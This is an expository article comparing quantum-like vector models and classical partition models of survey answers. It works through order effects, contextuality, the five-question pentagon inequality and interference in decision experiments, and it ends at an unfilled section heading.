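# Quantum-like and classical partition models of human judgement: testing contextuality with surveys

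## What the two models say about a survey respondent

People's answers to a survey question can depend on which questions came before it. Two families of mathematical models explain this differently. In a classical partition model, each respondent has a fixed type, and every question reveals only part of that type. In a quantum-like model, a respondent's state of mind may contain no answer until someone asks the question, and answering changes that state. The two models make the same predictions for much of the data, but they set different limits on how strongly answers can be correlated across several overlapping sets of questions. A survey can in principle measure those correlations.

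"Quantum-like" refers to the mathematics. Quantum cognition, the field that builds these models, uses quantum mechanics' rules for assigning probabilities but not its physics. *An overview of the quantum cognition research programme*, by Pothos, Trueblood and colleagues, assumes "a fully classical brain". *A Case for Applying an Abstracted Quantum Formalism to Cognition*, by Aerts, Broekaert and Gabora, likewise borrows the abstract formalism without its particles and fields. Some researchers hold that quantum physics matters to how neurons work, but this is a separate and heavily contested hypothesis, and no current quantum cognitive model relies on it, according to Pothos and Busemeyer's *Quantum Cognition* (2022).

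### One respondent, two explanations

*Yes, Prime Minister, question order does matter* (Brody, 2024) analyses an Ipsos poll based on a trick from a British television comedy. Ipsos interviewed 2,158 adults in Great Britain about bringing back national service. Half first answered four questions about youth unemployment, teenage crime, school discipline and young people's need for authority. The other half first answered four questions about the danger of war, the growth of armaments, teaching young people to kill, and forcing people to take up arms. In the first group, 45% then favoured national service and 38% did not. In the second group, 48% opposed it and 34% did not. In the final question, Ipsos asked one group whether they would "favour" the policy and the other whether they would "oppose" it, so the wording may account for part of the gap.

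Suppose a woman in the second group opposed national service but would have favoured it in the first. On the fixed-type account, she had a complete set of attitudes before the interview. She might value discipline and hate war, for example, and the questions each group heard would lead one of these attitudes to influence her answer. On the quantum-like account, she had no position on national service before the interview. The questions about guns and war put her in a state in which she was likely to oppose it, and she acquired a position by answering.

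Pothos and Busemeyer give the more everyday example of a teenager who is asked how the revision of his paper is going, and then what he will do on Friday night. The first question may make him anxious and so change how he understands the second. On the simplest classical view this should not happen, because an answer only reports what the person already knows and creates no new information. Pothos and Busemeyer cite several experiments against that view. In one, by Holyoak and Simon in 1999, people's ratings of the arguments in a hypothetical legal case fitted their verdict better after they had reached it.

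Such findings are evidence against models in which questions leave the respondent unchanged, but they are much weaker evidence against classical explanations in general. Brody argues that the Ipsos figures violate the law of total probability, which requires the overall share in favour to be the same whichever set of earlier answers one averages over. But this holds only if both groups were in the same state when they reached the last question, and the leading questions were meant to put them in different ones. In *Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories*, Tull and Ozawa (2026) proved that any data from questions asked in sequence fit some classical instrument model, where an instrument is a rule that gives both the probability of each answer and the respondent's state afterwards. They found that standard Bayesian models are too narrow for this, but that even simple deterministic instruments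 can show all the effects cited in favour of quantum-like models.

The Ipsos poll does not fit the standard quantum-like model either. Brody shows that if the model gives each of the three possible answers (yes, unsure, no) a single dimension, the top answer to one question can never be more popular than the top answer to the question before. In the first group, the top answer's share rose from 52% on the first question to 81% on the second. Brody found a more elaborate quantum scheme that can fit the figures, but only new experiments could establish its assumptions.

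### Types, contexts and joint distributions

An order effect alone does not show which model is right. Explaining what would requires some exact terms, which can all be illustrated with one invented example. A town council wants to know whether residents would close the high street to cars and whether they would pay more local tax for better buses. Suppose the following is true of the town.

| Latent type | Close the street? | Pay for buses? | Share of residents |
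|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | 30% |
| 2 | Yes | No | 20% |
| 3 | No | Yes | 10% |
| 4 | No | No | 40% |

A **latent type** is one complete description of a respondent, fixed before any question is asked. A resident of type 2 wants the street closed and will not pay for buses, whether or not anyone asks her. A **context** is one question, or one set of questions asked together, with its possible answers. The street question alone is a context, and types 1 and 2 look alike in it because both say yes. A form with both questions is another.

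The last column of the table is a **joint distribution**, which assigns a share to every combination of answers to all the questions. From it the council could work out that 50% would close the street (30 + 20) and 40% would pay for buses (30 + 10). The council could not work out the joint distribution from those two percentages, because shares of 20%, 30%, 20% and 30% for the four types would produce the same 50% and 40%.

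A **direct influence** is an ordinary causal effect of the context on how often people give an answer. If the form opens by mentioning a recent accident on the high street, support for closing the street might rise from 50% to 60%. The residents still have their types, but some answer differently because the form reminded them of the accident. The shift in the Ipsos poll looks like a direct influence.

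### Complementarity without contextuality

Now suppose the two questions interfere. Residents who have just backed the closure feel they ought to support the buses too, and residents who have just refused the tax turn against the closure. A type 2 resident who gets the street question first says yes twice and is counted as type 1. If she gets the tax question first, she says no twice and is counted as type 4. Type 2 residents, a fifth of the town, are therefore missing from the results in either order. This is an example of **complementarity**, which means that the council cannot ask one respondent all its questions without some answers disturbing others. Repeating a question does not solve the problem because, as *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements* (2014) points out, a respondent normally recognises the question and feels bound to give the same answer, unless she is willing to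 contradict herself.

The council can instead split its sample and ask each half one question. It then gets undisturbed figures of 50% and 40%, but never learns any single resident's type. A resident who says yes to the street question could be type 1 or 2, and one who says yes to the tax question could be type 1 or 3. Yet each resident has exactly one type throughout, and every figure the council collects follows from the table. Svozil (2026), in *Complementarity in Social Measurement*, calls this social complementarity. The ways of inquiring exclude one another although the thing being studied is definite, so the uncertainty is only in what the observer knows.

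**Contextuality** is a stronger condition. It holds when no single joint distribution over fixed, context-independent values can explain the answers in all the contexts. The council cannot detect it with a split sample, because some joint distribution always fits two questions asked separately. Multiplying the proportions for each question produces one, with 0.5 × 0.4 giving 20% for yes to both, and likewise for the other three combinations. The council needs overlapping contexts to exclude every joint distribution.

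Suppose the survey adds a third yes-no question, about a car park at the edge of town, and each resident answers two of the three, with the pair chosen at random. Suppose also that every resident says yes to exactly one of her two questions, and that each question gets a yes from half the people asked, whichever question accompanies it. Fixed answers cannot produce this result. If a resident has a fixed yes-or-no answer to each of the three questions, at least two of those answers must match, so at least one of the three possible pairs would draw matching answers from her. Across a large sample, at least a third of residents should therefore give two matching answers, but in this example none do.

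No answer became more or less frequent from one pair to another, so the frequencies show no direct influence. But a resident could produce exactly this pattern without a quantum-like mind, by tossing a coin to choose her first answer and then, for balance, giving the opposite answer to the second question. Contextuality rules out fixed answers that ignore the context, but it does not show how the respondents chose their answers.

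Writers on quantum cognition often use "contextual" more loosely. Pothos and Busemeyer call two questions contextual if the presence of one alters the respondent's perspective on the other, and the street and tax questions meet that standard. Pothos and colleagues explain that two such "incompatible" questions have no joint distribution in a quantum-like model, because certainty about one brings unavoidable uncertainty about the other. They call this uncertainty ontic, meaning that before the decision there is no fact about what the person will answer. But the data may still allow a joint distribution when the model has none. A quantum-like model of the split sample would predict 50% and 40%, and the table of fixed types fits those figures equally well. Direct influences can shift a question's answer frequencies between contexts. No single set of fixed answers can fit such shifts, so an analyst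 has to separate them from contextuality before treating a failure of fit as evidence of it.

### Where the two approaches came from

Niels Bohr suggested early on that complementarity might apply to human knowledge outside physics. Pothos and colleagues date the research programme from *Applications of quantum statistics in psychological studies of decision processes* (Aerts and Aerts, 1995). Aerts and Aerts wanted to bring the observer's role into statistics and judged classical probability theory inadequate for the purpose. Their central case was the opinion poll. *Towards a quantum evolutionary scheme* gives the example of a question about legalising soft drugs. Some respondents are already in favour, some are already against, and the rest make up their minds during the survey. In the worked example in *Quantum Structures*, 70% of respondents form their answer during the questioning.

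Aerts and colleagues describe a mechanical model in which a respondent's state is a point on the surface of a ball of radius 1. A question is an elastic band stretched through the centre of the ball between two opposite points, "yes" and "no". The point drops perpendicularly onto the band and sticks. The band then snaps at a random place, and the piece holding the point pulls it to one end. The answer is yes if the band snaps between the point and the "no" end. If the state lies at an angle θ from the "yes" end, that stretch has length 1 + cos θ. The whole band has length 2, so the probability of a yes is (1 + cos θ)/2, or cos²(θ/2). This matches the Born rule, quantum theory's probability rule, for the simplest quantum system. In the more general epsilon-model, which Aerts and Aerts used for the poll, the band can break only along part of its length, so a respondent whose point lands outside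 that part has a predetermined answer.

The experimenter may know the respondent's state exactly and still be unable to predict the answer, because they don't know where the band will break. Aerts and colleagues attribute quantum-like probabilities to this ignorance of how a context acts on a person, and classical probabilities to ignorance of the person's state. They add that for yes-no questions, the difference can show up mathematically only with three or more contexts.

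Andrei Khrennikov was another pioneer. His work dates from 1999, and he later extended it from psychology to finance. According to Emmanuel Pothos and Jerome Busemeyer, researchers applied the approach to data more widely after a 2009 special issue of the *Journal of Mathematical Psychology*, edited by Peter Bruza and Liane Gabora. Busemeyer and Bruza then wrote the field's standard textbook, and in 2013 Pothos and Busemeyer argued for the approach to a general audience of psychologists. Their favourite evidence included order effects in opinion polls, such as those in a Gallup poll about the honesty of Bill Clinton and Al Gore.

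The classical model comes from work on the foundations of quantum theory. In papers from 1978 and 1990, Ron Wright imagined an urn of black balls, each printed with one symbol in each of several colours. *Logical equivalence between generalized urn models and finite automata* (Svozil, 2018; journal version 2005) describes a viewer whose glasses let through only one colour, so that symbols in the other colours can't be seen against the black. One of Wright's urns holds five types of ball. Types 1 and 2 have the same red symbol, and types 1 and 3 the same green one, so the viewer can't tell 1 from 2 through red glasses or 1 from 3 through green ones. Each colour thus partitions the ball types into groups. Joining several such partitions at the groups they share gives a partition logic. In a survey, the respondents correspond to the balls and the questions to the glasses.

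Svozil proved that every urn of this kind has the same logical structure as some finite automaton, a machine that starts in a hidden state, responds to an input and then moves to a new state. The converse also holds. In the machines he constructs, a single input erases all trace of the starting state. The logic is therefore the same whether a question hides the rest of the respondent's type, as the glasses do, or destroys it, as the machine's input does. David Ellerman uses the term "partition logic" differently, for a logic whose objects are whole classifications instead of single answers. Svozil (2026) distinguishes the two meanings in *The Logic of Partitions and Partition Logics*.

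Svozil applied the construction to social science in *Complementarity in Social Measurement*, using six invented scenarios that range from job interviews to company audits. In the first, a written test identifies the strong analysts among the applicants but doesn't separate good communicators from beginners. An interview identifies the communicators but doesn't separate analysts from beginners. Each procedure would contaminate the other, so the firm must choose one per applicant. Svozil reports no survey data, but he observes that the same arrangement of questions can have either classical or quantum-like probabilities. He proposes a survey, with five questions in a ring, in which quantum-like probabilities could exceed what any mixture of fixed types allows.

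## Writing a partition model of a questionnaire

Five steps turn a questionnaire into a partition model. They work for job tests, opinion polls and anything else that sorts people by their answers, provided we assume each person has a fixed type.

1. List the latent types, so that every respondent belongs to exactly one.
2. Write each question as a partition of the types, with one group for each answer. The questions can offer different numbers of answers.
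3. Find the shared answers, which are the groups that occur in more than one partition.
4. List the 0-1 assignments. Each gives the value 1 to exactly one answer per question and 0 to the others, and gives a shared answer the same value in every question where it occurs. A 0-1 assignment is thus one consistent way of answering the whole questionnaire.
5. Mix the 0-1 assignments in any proportions that add up to 1. The model allows only the answer frequencies that some mixture produces.

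The technical papers call 0-1 assignments "two-valued" or "dispersion-free" states, because they leave nothing to chance.

### Four types of job applicant

In Svozil's personnel example, a firm can give each applicant a written test or an interview, but not both. He supposes there are four types of applicant.

| Latent type | Good at | Written test | Interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Star | Analysis and communication | Outstanding | Outstanding |
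| 2. Analyst | Analysis | Adequate | At-risk |
| 3. Communicator | Communication | At-risk | Adequate |
| 4. Developing | Neither yet | At-risk | At-risk |

Grouping the types by their result on the written test gives the partition {1}, {2}, {3, 4}. Grouping them by interview result gives {1}, {3}, {2, 4}. The group {1} occurs in both because the stars (type 1) are good at everything, so "Outstanding" is a shared answer.

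Each row of the table is a 0-1 assignment. The Analyst's row gives 1 to "Adequate" on the written test and to "At-risk" in the interview, and 0 to the other answers. A mixture of the rows weights them by λ₁, λ₂, λ₃ and λ₄, the shares of the four types among the applicants. The probability of an answer is the total share of the types in its group, so "At-risk" on the written test has probability λ₃ + λ₄. Suppose 10% of applicants are Stars, 30% Analysts, 20% Communicators and 40% Developing. If the firm gives a random half of them the written test, it should find about 10% Outstanding, 30% Adequate and 60% At-risk. If it interviews the other half, it should find about 10%, 20% and 70%, respectively.

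Under the model, "Outstanding" must be equally frequent in both halves, apart from sampling error. Because the groups {1}, {2} and {3} do not overlap, the shares for "Outstanding", "Adequate" on the test and "Adequate" in the interview also cannot add up to more than 100%.

This second restriction depends on the table having no applicant who is "Adequate" on both the test and the interview, which the firm may not have meant to assume. Svozil (2018), in *Faithful orthogonal representations of graphs from partition logics*, points out that two three-answer questions with one shared answer have five 0-1 assignments, not four. One gives 1 to "Outstanding", and the other four combine "Adequate" or "At-risk" on the test with "Adequate" or "At-risk" in the interview.

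Suppose the firm found 10% Outstanding on each procedure, 60% Adequate on the test and 50% Adequate in the interview. These add up to 120%, so the four types cannot produce them. Adding a fifth type solves this, because the pool could then consist of 10% who are Outstanding, 20% who are Adequate on both, 40% who are Adequate only on the test and 30% who are Adequate only in the interview. The five types can reproduce any results in which "Outstanding" is equally frequent on both procedures, since one can always multiply the proportions among the remaining applicants, as with the council's two questions. A failure of the four-type model would therefore show that the firm had left out a type, and would not be evidence against fixed types in general.

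Dvurečenskij, Pulmannová and Svozil (2018), in *Partition Logics, Orthoalgebras and Automata*, describe a physical system with the same structure, which they credit to Cohen. A firefly lives in a box with one window at the front and another at the side, each with a line down the middle. An observer at either window sees a light to the left or right of the line, or no light. "No light" is the shared answer, because an unlit firefly looks dark through both windows. A lit firefly can be in any of four quarters of the box, which makes five cases in all. Svozil's four applicants correspond to the four cases that remain if the firefly never lights up in one of the quarters.

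### When two answers count as one

Both procedures have a result called "At-risk", but it is not a shared answer, because it covers Communicators and Developing applicants, {3, 4}, on the written test and Analysts and Developing applicants, {2, 4}, in the interview. In the model, every applicant performs exactly according to type in both procedures. But a firm that treated the two results as one answer would see it rise from 60% on the test to 70% in the interview, and might conclude that interviews make people perform worse, or even that applicants have no fixed abilities.

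Answers with different names can also be the same answer. In Svozil's legal scenario, three bodies of law classify six uses of land. The same two uses are "Neutral" under customary law and "Discouraged" under religious law, so these two labels are one shared answer. "Permitted", however, covers a different pair of uses under each of the three codes.

Equal frequencies also don't establish that two outcomes are the same. If Analysts and Communicators each made up 25% of the pool, "At-risk" would be equally common on both procedures but would pick out different people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quantum Logic and Probability Theory* sets a stricter requirement: outcomes of two tests should count as the same only if they are equally probable in all states. In a partition model, a state is a mixture of types. If two groups differ by even one type, a pool made up entirely of that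 type would produce one outcome every time and the other never. Equal probability in every possible pool therefore means that the groups are identical, but a survey normally samples only one pool.

According to a note in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this rule follows the work of George Mackey, while Constantin Piron's approach treats outcomes as the same if they are certain in exactly the same states. Both rules are problematic when one measurement follows another, as in a questionnaire, where an earlier question may already have changed the respondent. Researchers have to argue for a shared answer from the way they built the questions. The frequencies can refute that argument but cannot establish it.

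### Five questions in a ring

Fixed types of respondent can always explain the answers to two questions that share an answer, so a test needs a larger structure. Svozil's structure has five questions, on immigration, healthcare, taxation, education and defence, arranged in a ring so that immigration follows defence. Each question sorts eleven types of respondent into three clusters of opinion, and shares one cluster with the question before it and another with the question after it.

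| Question | Shared with the question before | Not shared | Shared with the question after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | {1, 2, 3} | {4, 5, 7, 9, 11} | {6, 8, 10} |
| Healthcare | {6, 8, 10} | {1, 2, 4, 7, 11} | {3, 5, 9} |
| Taxation | {3, 5, 9} | {1, 4, 6, 10, 11} | {2, 7, 8} |
| Education | {2, 7, 8} | {1, 3, 9, 10, 11} | {4, 5, 6} |
| Defence | {4, 5, 6} | {7, 8, 9, 10, 11} | {1, 2, 3} |

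The five shared answers are {1, 2, 3}, {6, 8, 10}, {3, 5, 9}, {2, 7, 8} and {4, 5, 6}. In Svozil's reading, types 6, 8 and 10 oppose the prevailing immigration policy and support the prevailing healthcare policy. For {6, 8, 10} to be a shared answer, everyone who opposes the immigration policy must support the healthcare policy, and vice versa. Svozil stipulates this strong condition, but ordinary questions on the two subjects would almost certainly not meet it, in which case the limit derived below would not apply to them.

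The model has eleven types because there are exactly eleven possible 0-1 assignments. Two shared answers that are neighbours in the ring belong to the same question, so nobody can give both. An assignment can therefore choose no shared answers (one way), one (five ways) or two that are not neighbours (five ways). If neither of a question's shared answers is chosen, its third answer gets the 1. Unlike the list of job applicants, this list of eleven assignments is complete. Svozil obtained the partitions by numbering the assignments and recording, for each answer, which ones give it the value 1.

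Reading across the partitions gives a type's complete set of answers. Type 2, for example, is in {1, 2, 3} on immigration and defence, in {2, 7, 8} on taxation and education, and in the unshared cluster on healthcare. Svozil labels the three clusters supportive, moderate and opposed. On that labelling, type 1 supports the immigration policy and opposes the defence policy, which does not fit his suggestion that type 1 might be a "consistent moderate" with centrist views on all five issues. Only type 11 is in the moderate cluster on all five.

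### Why the shared answers cannot add up to more than 2

The **pentagon sum**, S, is the sum of the probabilities of the five shared answers. With fixed types, S is at most 2.

Suppose a type belongs to k of the shared answers. Each shared answer occurs in two questions, so the type gives a shared answer 2k times. It gives one answer to each of the five questions, so 2k is at most 5. Since k is a whole number, k is at most 2.

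The last step, rounding down, relies on the answers being fixed. Without it the limit would be 2.5, the value produced by giving every shared answer a probability of one half. Rounding down changes the limit only in rings with an odd number of questions. An odd ring of n questions has a limit of (n − 1)/2, which is 1 for the ring of three diagnostic instruments in Svozil's clinical scenario.

The limit for a single type carries over to any population. Writing λ₁ to λ₁₁ for the shares of the eleven types,

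S = (λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃) + (λ₆ + λ₈ + λ₁₀) + (λ₃ + λ₅ + λ₉) + (λ₂ + λ₇ + λ₈) + (λ₄ + λ₅ + λ₆).

No share occurs more than twice in S, and all eleven add up to 1, so S ≤ 2. Physicists call this the Klyachko–Bub–Stairs inequality. *Pentagrams and Paradoxes* (Badziąg, Bengtsson and colleagues, 2009) gives the equivalent argument for a physics experiment. At most two of the five outcomes can have the preassigned value 1, so the observed frequencies cannot total more than 2, however the experimenter prepares the system. Likewise, a survey researcher can apply the bound without knowing how common each type is.

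Some populations reach the limit. Types 2, 3, 5, 6 and 8 each belong to two shared answers. If the population consists of these five types in equal numbers, every shared answer contains two of them and has a probability of 0.4. For example, {1, 2, 3} gets 0.2 from type 2 and 0.2 from type 3. Every other answer contains one of the five types and has a probability of 0.2. Each question's probabilities add up to 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 1, and S = 5 × 0.4 = 2.

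Collecting the terms in the sum shows how far any other population falls short:

S = 2 − (λ₁ + λ₄ + λ₇ + λ₉ + λ₁₀) − 2λ₁₁.

Each type that belongs to only one shared answer lowers S below its classical limit of 2 by that type's share of the population, and type 11, which belongs to none, lowers it by twice its share. A population spread evenly over all eleven types would have S = 15/11, or about 1.36. The limit is therefore hard to approach unless the sample happens to consist mostly of people whose types belong to two shared answers, or the questions steer respondents towards the shared answers. A quantum-like model allows S to reach √5, or about 2.236, but a population has to get close to 2 before this higher limit can make a difference.

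### The same model as an urn

The model could be built as Wright's generalized urn, which uses black balls and coloured glasses. Each colour stands for a question, and the symbol printed in that colour stands for the answer. Svozil's *Contexts in quantum, classical and partition logic* explains how to paint the balls. Each 0-1 assignment gets its own type of ball, painted in each colour with the symbol of the answer that has the value 1. If two questions share that answer, the same symbol is painted in both colours.

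The ring of five therefore needs eleven types of ball and five colours. The symbol a stands for the shared answer {1, 2, 3}, and d stands for {2, 7, 8}. A type 2 ball has an a in the immigration and defence colours, a d in the taxation and education colours, and the symbol for the unshared answer in the healthcare colour. Someone wearing immigration glasses who draws this ball sees only the a in the immigration colour, and cannot tell the ball from one of type 1 or type 3.

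Filling the urn with equal numbers of types 2, 3, 5, 6 and 8 reproduces the population that reaches the limit. An experimenter would draw a ball, look at it through one randomly chosen pair of glasses, put it back and repeat. Each shared symbol would appear in about 40% of the draws where the glasses could reveal it, and the five frequencies would total about 2. The total for a single run might slightly exceed 2 by chance, but no choice of balls can raise the expected total above 2. Svozil quotes the general statement from Wright's *The state of the pentagon. A nonclassical example* (1978) that "every urn weight is 'classical'", meaning that it is a mixture of 0-1 assignments.

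Wright's 1990 paper adds a rule he called the constancy axiom. If a symbol can appear in two colours, any ball that has it in one colour must have it in the other. In a questionnaire, this means that an answer shared by two questions must pick out the same types in both. Svozil drops the rule in his version of the urn, so a symbol can have unrelated meanings in different colours. His four-ball urn for the job applicants' structure uses this freedom. Balls 3 and 4 have an orange c and balls 2 and 4 have a blue c, so the letter c behaves exactly like the label "At-risk". Someone building a model from a printed questionnaire cannot tell from the wording of the answers whether the constancy axiom holds.

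### Definite types and a non-Boolean logic

The answers to a single question obey Boolean logic, the ordinary logic of "and", "or" and "not". The three results of the written test can be combined into eight propositions, from the impossible ("none of these") to the certain ("one of these"). The interview also has eight. The two sets share four propositions: the impossible one, the certain one, "Outstanding" and "not Outstanding". Pasting the sets together at these four gives a structure of 8 + 8 − 4 = 12 propositions, called L₁₂.

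L₁₂ is not Boolean because it lacks some of the combinations that Boolean logic requires. For example, "This applicant is an Analyst or a Communicator" is true or false of every applicant, but it is not among the twelve propositions because neither procedure can isolate the corresponding group, {2, 3}.

As a result, the distributive law of logic fails. In the fuller version of the model, which has a fifth type who is Adequate on both procedures, anyone rated Adequate in the interview must be either Adequate or At-risk on the written test. By the distributive law, "Adequate in the interview" should then divide into two cases, "Adequate in the interview and Adequate on the test" and "Adequate in the interview and At-risk on the test". Each case describes a single type, which the firm cannot establish with one procedure. L₁₂ contains neither case, so the division is impossible within it.

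The applicants still have definite types. Hilary Putnam argued in the 1960s that quantum mechanics had shown classical logic to be mistaken, but the entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out a more modest reading. If a theory is about the outcomes of measurements, and some of those measurements are incompatible, we should expect the logic of outcomes to be non-Boolean, and this implies nothing about logic itself. This reading is clearly right for L₁₂. Adding a proposition for every possible group of the five types restores a Boolean logic, with 32 propositions, though the firm has no way to test the extra ones.

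Such a repair is possible only if the structure has a **separating set** of 0-1 assignments, which means that for any two different propositions, at least one assignment gives them different values. Dvurečenskij and colleagues proved that a structure pasted together from Boolean logics is a partition logic if and only if it has a separating set. Every partition logic has one because two different groups of types differ by at least one type, and the assignment belonging to that type gives 1 to one group and 0 to the other. Conversely, if a structure has a separating set, one can treat each 0-1 assignment as a type and represent each proposition by the set of assignments that make it true. Separation ensures that different propositions get different sets.

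Some questionnaires can be shown to fail the condition before anyone answers them. Svozil's example is a ring of five contexts with two more running across it. It has only five 0-1 assignments, and several answers that are distinct in the structure receive the same value in all five, so no list of fixed types could tell them apart. In quantum theory, the full set of propositions has no 0-1 assignments at all when the vector space has more than two dimensions.

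A separating set of types can still rule out some combinations of answers. The structure that Svozil calls the Kochen–Specker "bug" has seven questions, thirteen answers and fourteen 0-1 assignments, which are enough to build an urn model. But two of its answers never both have the value 1, even though they never appear in the same question. If types are fixed, nobody who would give one of these answers could give the other, so their probabilities add up to at most 1. *Which Classicality?* (2026) therefore treats separation as one of several conditions. Others are that 0-1 assignments exist and that they are "unital", meaning that each answer has the value 1 in at least one of them. Svozil confirms that L₁₂ is unital and separating.

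For the ring of five, the eleven assignments separate all the answers, so a population with fixed types could always have produced the questionnaire's pattern of shared and mutually exclusive answers. However, such a population may not be able to produce the frequencies of those answers. As Svozil shows, the same ring can also be represented by vectors in three-dimensional space, and the frequencies those vectors generate need not match any mixture of the eleven types.

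## Writing a vector model of the same questionnaire

A vector model describes each respondent by a direction in a space, where a partition model would use a type. To turn a questionnaire into one:

1. Choose a space. It needs at least as many dimensions as the longest question has answers.
2. Assign each answer a subspace, meaning a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent through the origin. The answers to one question must be at right angles to one another and together fill the space. A shared answer keeps the same subspace in every question where it occurs.
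3. Set the **state vector**, an arrow of length 1 that stands for the respondent's state of mind before the first question.
4. Apply the **Born rule**. Drop a perpendicular from the tip of the arrow onto an answer's subspace. The arrow from the origin to that point is the projection, and its squared length is the probability of the answer. By Pythagoras' theorem, the probabilities of all the answers to a question add up to 1.
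5. Once the respondent has answered, replace the state vector with its projection onto that answer's subspace, and stretch the projection back to length 1 ("renormalise" it). Then return to step 4 for the next question.

If respondents start in different states, the model averages their probabilities.

The town council's four latent types fit this scheme if each type has its own axis in a four-dimensional space and the state vector has the coordinates √0.3, √0.2, √0.1 and √0.4. The plane containing the first two axes represents "yes" to closing the street, and the squared length of the projection onto it is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. After that answer, the renormalised state gives a probability of 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 for "yes" to the buses, so the probability of two yeses is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. In the other order it is 0.4 × 0.75, which is also 0.3. The order makes no difference because both questions use the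 same four axes. Pothos and Busemeyer call such questions compatible and note that everything about them is classical. A vector model can therefore reproduce any partition model by giving every type an axis. Its predictions differ from a partition model's only when questions use different axes.

### Two questions in a plane

The smallest example has two yes-no questions, A and B, in a plane. "Yes to A" lies along the line at 0° and "no to A" along the line at 90°. "Yes to B" lies at 60° and "no to B" at 150°. The state vector points at 20°. The squared length of its projection onto a line is the squared cosine of the angle between them, so the probability of "yes to A", asked first, is cos² 20° = 0.883. After that answer, the respondent's state is at 0°, which is 60° from "yes to B", so the probability of a second yes is cos² 60° = 0.25. The probability of yes to both when A is asked first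 is the product, 0.221.

If B is asked first, its "yes" direction is 40° from the state, so "yes" has probability cos² 40° = 0.587. That answer moves the state to 60°, where "yes" to A again has probability 0.25. The probability of "yes" to both is therefore only 0.587 × 0.25 = 0.147.

| Answers | A asked first | B asked first |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 0.221 | 0.147 |
| Yes to A, no to B | 0.662 | 0.310 |
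| No to A, yes to B | 0.088 | 0.440 |
| No to both | 0.029 | 0.103 |

The overall frequency of "yes to B" falls from 0.587 when B comes first to about 0.31 when it comes second. Answering A moves the state from 20° to either 0° or 90°. For most respondents it moves to 0°, which is further from "yes to B" than 20° is. The two answers match a quarter of the time in either order, an instance of the QQ equality.

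The theory doesn't require two questions to be 60° apart, so a researcher normally estimates the angles from the answers. The model can still fail to fit the data, because two angles have to account for the six independent proportions in the table (three for each order).

The same geometry can make a combination of two answers more probable than one of them alone. In a well-known experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda who sounded like a feminist and unlike a bank teller. People tended to rate "feminist and bank teller" as more likely than "bank teller". Tull and Ozawa reproduce a model in which Linda's description puts the state 9° from "feminist" and 81° from "bank teller", with 72° between the two answers. Judged alone, "bank teller" has probability cos² 81° = 0.024. The probability of deciding first that Linda is a feminist and then that she is a bank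 teller is cos² 9° × cos² 72° = 0.093. To explain the result, the model has to assume that people who read the combined description think about feminism first.

### Interference

In the plane, asking A first changed the frequency of "yes to B" even after adding up the results for both answers to A. Researchers call this an interference effect. The standard data come from *Empirical comparison of Markov and quantum models of decision making* (Busemeyer, Wang and Lambert-Mogiliansky, 2009). In the experiment, 26 students saw photographs of faces and were asked to classify each face as a "good guy" or a "bad guy", to choose whether to "attack" or "withdraw", or to do both. The students knew that narrow faces more often belonged to bad guys, and that bad guys were more often hostile.

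When students categorised narrow faces first, they called 17% of them good and attacked 41% of those. They called the other 83% bad and attacked 63% of those. The total attack rate was 0.17 × 0.41 + 0.83 × 0.63 = 0.59. When they only had to choose an action, the rate was 0.69. For 20 of the 26 students, the rate was higher when they only chose an action (p = 0.018).

0.69 is higher than the attack rate for either category. If students who were only choosing an action had categorised the face first, their attack rate would have been between 41% and 63%, whatever proportion of faces they put in each category. Pothos and Busemeyer cite a similar result from a Prisoner's Dilemma game, in which 37% of players cooperated when they did not know the opponent's move, compared with 3% when they knew the opponent had defected and 16% when they knew the opponent had cooperated.

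In a vector model, the state before categorising has one component along "good" and another along "bad". Categorising the face leaves only one of them, so the probabilities of the two routes to "attack" simply add up: 0.07 for good and attack, and 0.52 for bad and attack. If nobody asks for a category, both components remain. The model then adds their projections onto "attack" before squaring, which produces an extra term:

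P(attack) = 0.52 + 0.07 + 2√(0.52 × 0.07) cos θ.

The angle θ, called the phase, determines whether the two contributions reinforce or cancel each other. With real coordinates, they can only point in the same or opposite directions, so cos θ is 1 or −1 and the attack rate is 0.97 or 0.21. Complex coordinates allow any value in between. To get 0.69, the extra term must equal 0.10, so cos θ = 0.10/0.382, or about 0.26, and θ is about 1.31 radians (75°). Tull and Ozawa print 1.31π, but this must be a slip, since that phase would give an attack rate of 0.38.

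Fitting the phase is a weak test, because some phase would have fitted any attack rate from 0.21 to 0.97. The model uses three adjustable numbers to fit four observed proportions, which leaves only one constraint. Because "good" and "bad" are at right angles in the plane, the attack rates after the two categories must add up to 1. For narrow faces they add up to 1.04, which is close. For wide faces, which were more often good guys, the rates were 0.35 and 0.52, which add up to only 0.87.

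The two-dimensional model therefore fails for the wide faces. Tull and Ozawa attribute this to the lack of a suitable phase, but the figures from Busemeyer and colleagues do allow one, with cos θ about 0.04. The attack rate was almost the same whether students had categorised the wide faces (0.37) or not (0.39), so there was little interference to explain. Busemeyer and colleagues attribute the failure to the other constraint. In their averages over both question orders, the attack rate after "bad" was 0.53, but the model required 0.64, given the rate after "good".

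The researchers replaced the plane with a four-dimensional space that has an axis for each combination of category and action. "Attack" is then a plane, and the two rates no longer have to add up to 1. This model produces interference only if students adjust their beliefs about the face to suit the action they are leaning towards, which the researchers relate to cognitive dissonance. Its fitted values match the wide-face averages to two decimal places. For narrow faces that students do not categorise, it gives an attack rate of 0.74, compared with the observed 0.69.

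The experiment also put all the single-question trials in the last of seven blocks, on the second day, so practice or fatigue might account for part of the difference. Busemeyer and colleagues saw no systematic change over the first six blocks, which makes this less likely but does not rule it out. An earlier study by James Townsend and colleagues found significant deviations for narrow faces in 38 of 138 participants, when chance would produce about seven. *Applying Quantum Principles to Psychology* (2014) reports smaller differences for the same task. For bad-guy faces, the attack rate was 0.62 without categorising and 0.56 with it. But the rate after an explicit "bad" was 0.61, so silent categorising could almost explain these figures.

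A classical model can also fit the interference if it lets categorising change the student's state. Tull and Ozawa give one with three hidden states: "not yet asked", "yes" and "no". A student who has not been asked attacks a narrow face with probability 0.69. One who has just categorised it attacks with probability 0.41 or 0.63, depending on the answer. The model reproduces the data exactly, but only because its probabilities all come from the data. Kim (2026), in *Contextual Probability and Operational Minimality in Tug-of-War Decision Making*, points out that neither the categorisation studies nor the Prisoner's Dilemma experiment tests the five-question inequality. Testing that inequality requires a model of the ring.

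### Five vectors for the ring

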